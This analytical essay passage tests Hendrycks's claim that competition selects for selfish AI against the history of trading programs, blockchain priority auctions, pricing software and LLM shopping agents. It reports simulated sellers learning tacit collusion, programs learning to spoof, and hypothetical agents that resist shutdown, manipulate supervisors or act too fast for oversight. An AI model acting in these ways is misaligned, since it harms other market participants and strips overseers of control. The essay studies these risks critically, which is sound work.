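XTX has grown without the general rule change it wanted. Revenue at its UK business rose 44% to $5.3 billion in 2025. The Wall Street Journal attributes the industry's turn towards prediction to physical limits on how much faster trading can get. Better forecasting seems to have become more valuable even though most exchanges still reward the orders that arrive first.

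## What the trading record implies for AI systems in other markets

Some researchers expect competition among AI systems to favour selfish and power-seeking ones, much as natural selection favours aggression in some animals. Trading programs have competed for about four decades, so their history offers some evidence on that prediction. It also suggests which market features favour speed or strategic depth, and we can look for those features in markets where AI systems have only recently begun to compete.

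### The argument that competition makes AI selfish

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues from two premises that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces that adopt the most effective systems will beat those that hold back. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

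Hendrycks supports the first premise by pointing out that natural selection doesn't depend on biology. It requires that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. Trading programs meet all three conditions. Firms run many different programs, build new ones from old ones and drop those that lose money.

For the second premise, Hendrycks describes traits that would help an AI system spread. A company is less likely to switch off a system that its daily work depends on. A system with more money and influence can achieve more for its user. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Merely appearing useful can also help a system spread. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature, such as kinship and reciprocity, are unlikely to make AI systems treat people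 well.

He uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, regardless of the system's intent. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more cautious. It distinguishes the training of a single system from the later choices by developers, users and regulators that determine which systems stay in use. It suggests that systems could become aggressive or deceptive if people select them for outperforming others, since one system's gain is then another's loss.

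In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), language models played a game that rewarded cooperation, and later generations inherited the successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among copies of Claude, started at about 70% and declined among copies of GPT-4, and often fell below 60% among copies of Gemini. The same selection process can therefore produce different results depending on the systems it starts with. The models are now old, and the researchers ran the experiment only five times for each.

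*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses trading mainly through the Flash Crash of 2010. It argues that competition forces trading programs to act much faster than the people who supervise them, so people have less chance to step in when something goes wrong. This argument requires only that speed is profitable and that people react more slowly than programs, so it could be true even if no program ever became selfish.

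### What decides between speed and depth

The value of speed in trading depends mainly on whether the first valid response takes the whole profit. If it does, a fast, crude rule can beat a much better forecast. Accuracy matters more when several traders can profit or have to outbid each other.

The longer an opportunity lasts, the more time a system can spend on accuracy. A large model is too slow to help in a race that ends within microseconds, but it can improve a position that a firm holds for days.

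A market can reward both speed and depth if firms can do most of the thinking in advance, as when a large model sets the threshold that a fast chip acts on. This works best when the possible events are few and easy to describe. It is harder to prepare an answer to every question a customer might ask.

Competition can favour good judgement only if somebody can recognise it. A firm quickly finds out whether it is winning races for speed, but it can take years to tell whether a slow strategy's profits came from skill or luck. In the meantime, competition may reward whatever looks good, as it did with the heavily indebted funds of 2007.

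People write the rules of a market, and changing those rules can change which abilities are rewarded, as auctions and speed bumps showed. Blockchain trading is another example, and anyone can inspect its records.

### Arbitrum puts first place up for auction

Arbitrum is a blockchain network, which keeps a public record of transactions. It processes them more cheaply than Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and then records the results there. A single intermediary, the sequencer, sets the order of transactions, and until April 2025 it generally processed them in order of arrival.

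Trading bots on Arbitrum use a form of latency arbitrage. When a cryptocurrency's price moves on a large conventional exchange such as Binance, the automated exchanges on Arbitrum may still offer the old price, and the first bot to arrive can trade at it. But messages reach the sequencer by unpredictable routes, so a slightly faster machine helps less than it would on a stock exchange. Bots therefore send several copies of the same transaction to improve the chance that one arrives early, and they pay a fee for each copy that fails.

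Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, treat this as a lottery in which every copy is a ticket. If N bots compete for a prize of V and each copy costs C, each bot sends:

copies per bot = (N − 1)/N² · V/C

Suppose five bots compete for $10 and a copy costs 10 cents. Each sends 16 copies, so together they spend $8 to win $10. With twenty bots, they would spend $9.50. As in the race model by Budish and colleagues, competitors spend most of the prize trying to win it. On Arbitrum this spending is publicly visible, whereas a trading firm's spending on chips and cables is private.

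On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions priority for one minute at a time. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds during that minute. Capponi and Zhu predict that this will reduce the total number of copies, because the losing bidders have less reason to send them, and that the money will go to the network instead.

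In a comparison with four similar networks for two months before and after the change, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.7 standard deviations relative to the others. Revenue from failed copies and auction payments rose by about the same amount. A separate analysis of Arbitrum alone implies that repeated transactions fell by 36% to 44%, depending on which other factors are included. This is fairly good evidence that bots responded to the new rule, but only Arbitrum changed its rules, so something else that happened there that spring could have affected the result.

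Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, take a less favorable view of the auction. Their data run to April 2026 and show that 30.49% of priority transactions failed. The failure rate for all Arbitrum transactions fell only from 13.83% to 12.61%. These findings are compatible with Capponi and Zhu's, because Capponi and Zhu counted repeated transactions in the first two months, while Messias and Ferreira Torres counted failures of every kind over a year. Capponi and Zhu's model also predicts that the auction's winner will send more copies than any losing bidder. The auction seems to have reduced duplication without making speculative attempts rare.

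### What the auction rewarded instead

A bidder for priority must estimate what the next minute will be worth at least 15 seconds before it starts. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well bidders did this in August 2025. It estimated the winners' profits by comparing the price of each trade on Arbitrum with the price on Binance five seconds later.

| | Wintermute | Selini Capital |
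|---|---|---|
| Minutes won | 21,237 | 20,831 |
| Estimated trading profit | $578,000 | $496,000 |
| Paid for priority | $342,000 | $237,000 |
| Profit left | $236,000 | $259,000 |
| Correlation of winning bids with profit that minute | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The correlations leave out trades that lost money, because some of them probably served another purpose. Including them lowers the correlations to 0.19 and 0.16. Bidders were much better at recognising busy periods than at picking out particular minutes. When Mamageishvili and colleagues added up bids and profits over 30 minutes, the correlation rose above 0.8.

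The bidders' forecasts were fairly simple. Profits in one minute were related to bids for the next, which suggests that bidders partly assumed the recent past would continue. That assumption is sensible because arbitrage profits depend heavily on how much prices move, and price swings tend to cluster. The auction made forecasting more important, but the evidence does not show that it rewarded elaborate models.

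Priority could also leave more time for computation. A winner could spend 100 milliseconds of its 200-millisecond head start on a better calculation and still beat rivals that responded immediately by the same route. In NVIDIA's tests, a network with 16.7 million weights took about a seven-thousandth of that time. Nobody seems to have measured whether winners use their head start this way.

The auction's profits went to a few participants. Wintermute, Selini and a service called Kairos won 99.74% of the auctions, according to Messias and Ferreira Torres. Winning requires capital and a business that can use the priority, and the firms already had both. The average winner sent a priority transaction in only about 11% of the blocks (batches of transactions) during the minute it had won.

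Kairos changed the competition again by buying minutes at auction and reselling access one transaction at a time, so its customers can wait until they see an opportunity instead of predicting one. From mid-February 2026 it won about 91% of the auctions, and Wintermute and Selini seem to have become its customers. The average price of a minute fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65. Kairos offers dedicated lanes for trades in which delay matters most, so some of the competition over speed may have moved inside its service.

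Arbitrum's experience fits the conditions from trading quite well. Changing the rule changed what firms spent money on, even though the opportunities stayed much the same. But the firms then found a way to avoid the forecasting the new rule required, and a market designer who wants to reward strategic depth should expect similar workarounds.

### Petrol stations that match each other's prices

If one petrol station changes its price first, its rival can respond an hour later and still sell petrol. Based on the conditions in trading, we would expect speed to matter less here, but it can be very valuable for a different reason.

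Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour and earn 10 cents a litre, or €10 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 50 litres an hour of sales from the other, so it earns 8 cents on 150 litres, or €12 an hour. Once the rival matches the cut, each station sells 100 litres an hour again and earns €8. Suppose prices then stay low for three hours.

If the rival takes five hours to respond, the station that cut its price gains €10 and then loses €6, so the cut was worth making. If the rival responds in five minutes, the station gains only 17 cents before losing €6. Fast matching makes price cuts unprofitable, which removes the reason to compete and lets both stations keep their prices high. Speed has a different effect in share trading, where a faster rival takes the profit from an opportunity.

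Software can learn this pattern by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied simulated sellers that used Q-learning, the method behind Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held under different costs, demand and numbers of sellers.

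Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in real markets. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes they found happened around the time the software became available.

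A station might also buy software because its profits are already changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The researchers therefore used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. In a working-paper version, Assad reports that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by 9% where stations had local competitors. In markets with two stations, average margins rose by 28% if both adopted but did not change if only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would be just over 2 cents.

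Stations without local competitors did not gain, although software that forecast demand better should have helped them too. The profit therefore seems to have come from how the stations responded to each other. Price records cannot show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or simply matched every cut quickly, and in the example above a simple matching rule is enough.

The German evidence therefore supports a claim about how programs interact more than one about how intelligent they are. It also shows how a program's value can depend on what its competitors use, as it did in the trading tournaments. A market-wide average cannot show whether the first station to adopt the software gained at its rival's expense, so it is unclear what drove adoption before both stations had it.

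### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Language models can now search for products and negotiate for customers, and businesses can use them to reply. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated markets for restaurants and building contractors in which both sides use language models. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a catalogue, messages restaurants, receives proposals and pays for one. The restaurants' agents know their own menus and prices but not the customer's budget.

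The best models came close to the best possible results for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

If an agent is ten times as likely to accept the first proposal it receives as any other, the first of three proposals will win 83% of the time. At thirty times, it will win 94%. If two restaurants compete for an order under the tenfold advantage, the slower one wins about 9% of the time. If it switches to a quicker model and replies first half the time, its share rises to 50%. To reach 50% through better food while still replying second, it would have to offset the full tenfold advantage.

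The buyers' own behaviour creates this race. A customer choosing a restaurant for dinner could wait a minute, the restaurants would still have tables, and no exchange awards the order to whoever replies first, so most of the conditions from trading suggest that quality should win. Predictions about whether a market will reward speed should therefore consider how buyers behave as well as the market's formal rules.

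It should also be easier to fix than a race on an exchange, because a developer would not need permission from a marketplace that profits from the race. The developer could make a shopping agent wait for several proposals and compare them in random order, much like the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed for shares.

Whether developers will do so depends partly on feedback. A customer who gets an acceptable meal never sees the better one that the agent ignored, so may have no reason to change agents. Systematic tests can supply the missing information. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, treats the first-proposal effect as something a model must overcome before its choices can reveal any preferences. If an agent simply takes the first hotel on the list, its choice doesn't show how much more it would pay for a better one.

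The marketplace results come from models available in October 2025, and newer ones may have less of this bias. The experiment also measured what the customers' agents rewarded, not how businesses adapt over months. But if the bias persisted in real markets, the trading record gives good reason to expect businesses to spend money on faster replies.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

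A trading program can usually only place, change or cancel orders, and other software often limits the size of its positions. It cannot persuade its owner to keep it running. The AI agents in Hendrycks's argument might manage staff, control bank accounts and design other AI systems. The fact that no trading program has resisted being switched off in forty years is therefore weak evidence about agents that would have the means to resist.

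Trading results are also unusually easy to measure. If a program loses money on a thousand trades a day, the losses soon become obvious. Judging whether a business adviser or a research assistant gave the best possible answer is much harder, which leaves more room for systems that only appear useful. The trading record may therefore understate the danger of such systems in other markets.

People revise trading programs, too. The Price equation, a general description of evolution that Hendrycks uses, separates this revision from selection. Let z be some trait of a program and w the factor by which the program's capital grows. The average trait, weighted by capital, changes by:

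Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

The first term is the effect of selection. Cov(w, z) measures how strongly growth goes together with the trait, and w̄ is average growth. In the second term, Δz is the change that people or learning make to each program, and E means the average.

Suppose two programs start with equal capital. One spends 10 microseconds checking each order and the other spends 2, for an average of 6. The quicker program's capital grows by half, while the slower one's stays the same. The average weighted by capital falls to 5.2 microseconds, so selection has reduced checking. Then, in response to an accident at another firm, the owners add 3 microseconds of checks to both programs. The average rises to 8.2 because the owners' revision added more checking than selection had removed.

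Automated Trading Desk removed risk controls to save time, while Hudson River Trading accepts the delay that its safety checks cause. Keeping such safeguards depends on people understanding what they are changing and having time to change it. If AI systems took over the design of their successors, as Hendrycks expects, people might have much less influence over these design choices.

Hendrycks's claim that weaker constraints give an agent an advantage is true of trading programs only if breaking the law is profitable after penalties. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, spoofing raised a manipulator's profit by about 2% in the smaller markets. For a firm earning $100 million a year, that would be an extra $2 million. A one-in-ten chance each year of a $50 million penalty would cost the firm $5 million a year on average, so honest firms would grow faster. If the chance were one in fifty, the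 average cost would be only $1 million a year, and selection would favour the spoofers.

Financial regulators can demand records that identify who sent each order, and exchanges can change their rules or exclude a firm. But the dispute between Eurex and Mosaic Finance and the case against Jane Street in India show how hard it can be to establish what a firm did and whether it was allowed. AI systems would face weaker limits in a market where nobody keeps such records.

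### Did trading programs seek resources for themselves?

The best case that trading competition favoured selfish behaviour starts from Hendrycks's definition, under which behaviour is selfish if it helps a system spread at a cost to others, whether or not the system intends it. Trading programs replaced people on exchange floors. Firms copied the ones that worked, gave them money to trade with and built data centres for them. Jane Street's $6 billion purchase of computing shows how many resources a successful technology can attract. In simulations, programs rewarded only for profit also learned to spoof and to collude at other traders' expense, although nobody had told them to. By that definition, trading competition has favoured some selfish behaviour.

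The programs, however, did not decide to acquire any of those resources or control what happened to the profits. At Jane Street, people bought the computers. Renaissance Technologies did not let the Medallion fund's profits accumulate indefinitely. Automated Trading Desk kept replacing its algorithms, even ones that had been profitable. Knight's router did build up huge positions that nobody wanted, but only because of a software fault.

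This second account fits the trading record much better. The firms kept the profits, bought the machines, hired the researchers and lobbied for favourable rules. Their programs were one means of doing this. A firm with profitable programs could grow, but it would drop a program as soon as it had a better one.

Hendrycks could accept all this and still be right about future AI. His broad definition includes a trading program that takes over a dealer's job, but his most serious warning is about systems that manipulate their supervisors or prevent people from switching them off. Evidence of ordinary automation supports the broader idea but gives little support to the warning. The programs that reached the market had little opportunity to develop these more dangerous behaviors, so it is only mildly reassuring that they didn't.

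Trading gives much stronger support to the narrower warning in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Competition did make trading decisions too fast for a person to approve, and Automated Trading Desk lost $3 million in 52 seconds. The faulty program caused this loss without trying to gain anything for itself, because it had money, access to a market and permission to act before anyone could check what it was doing.
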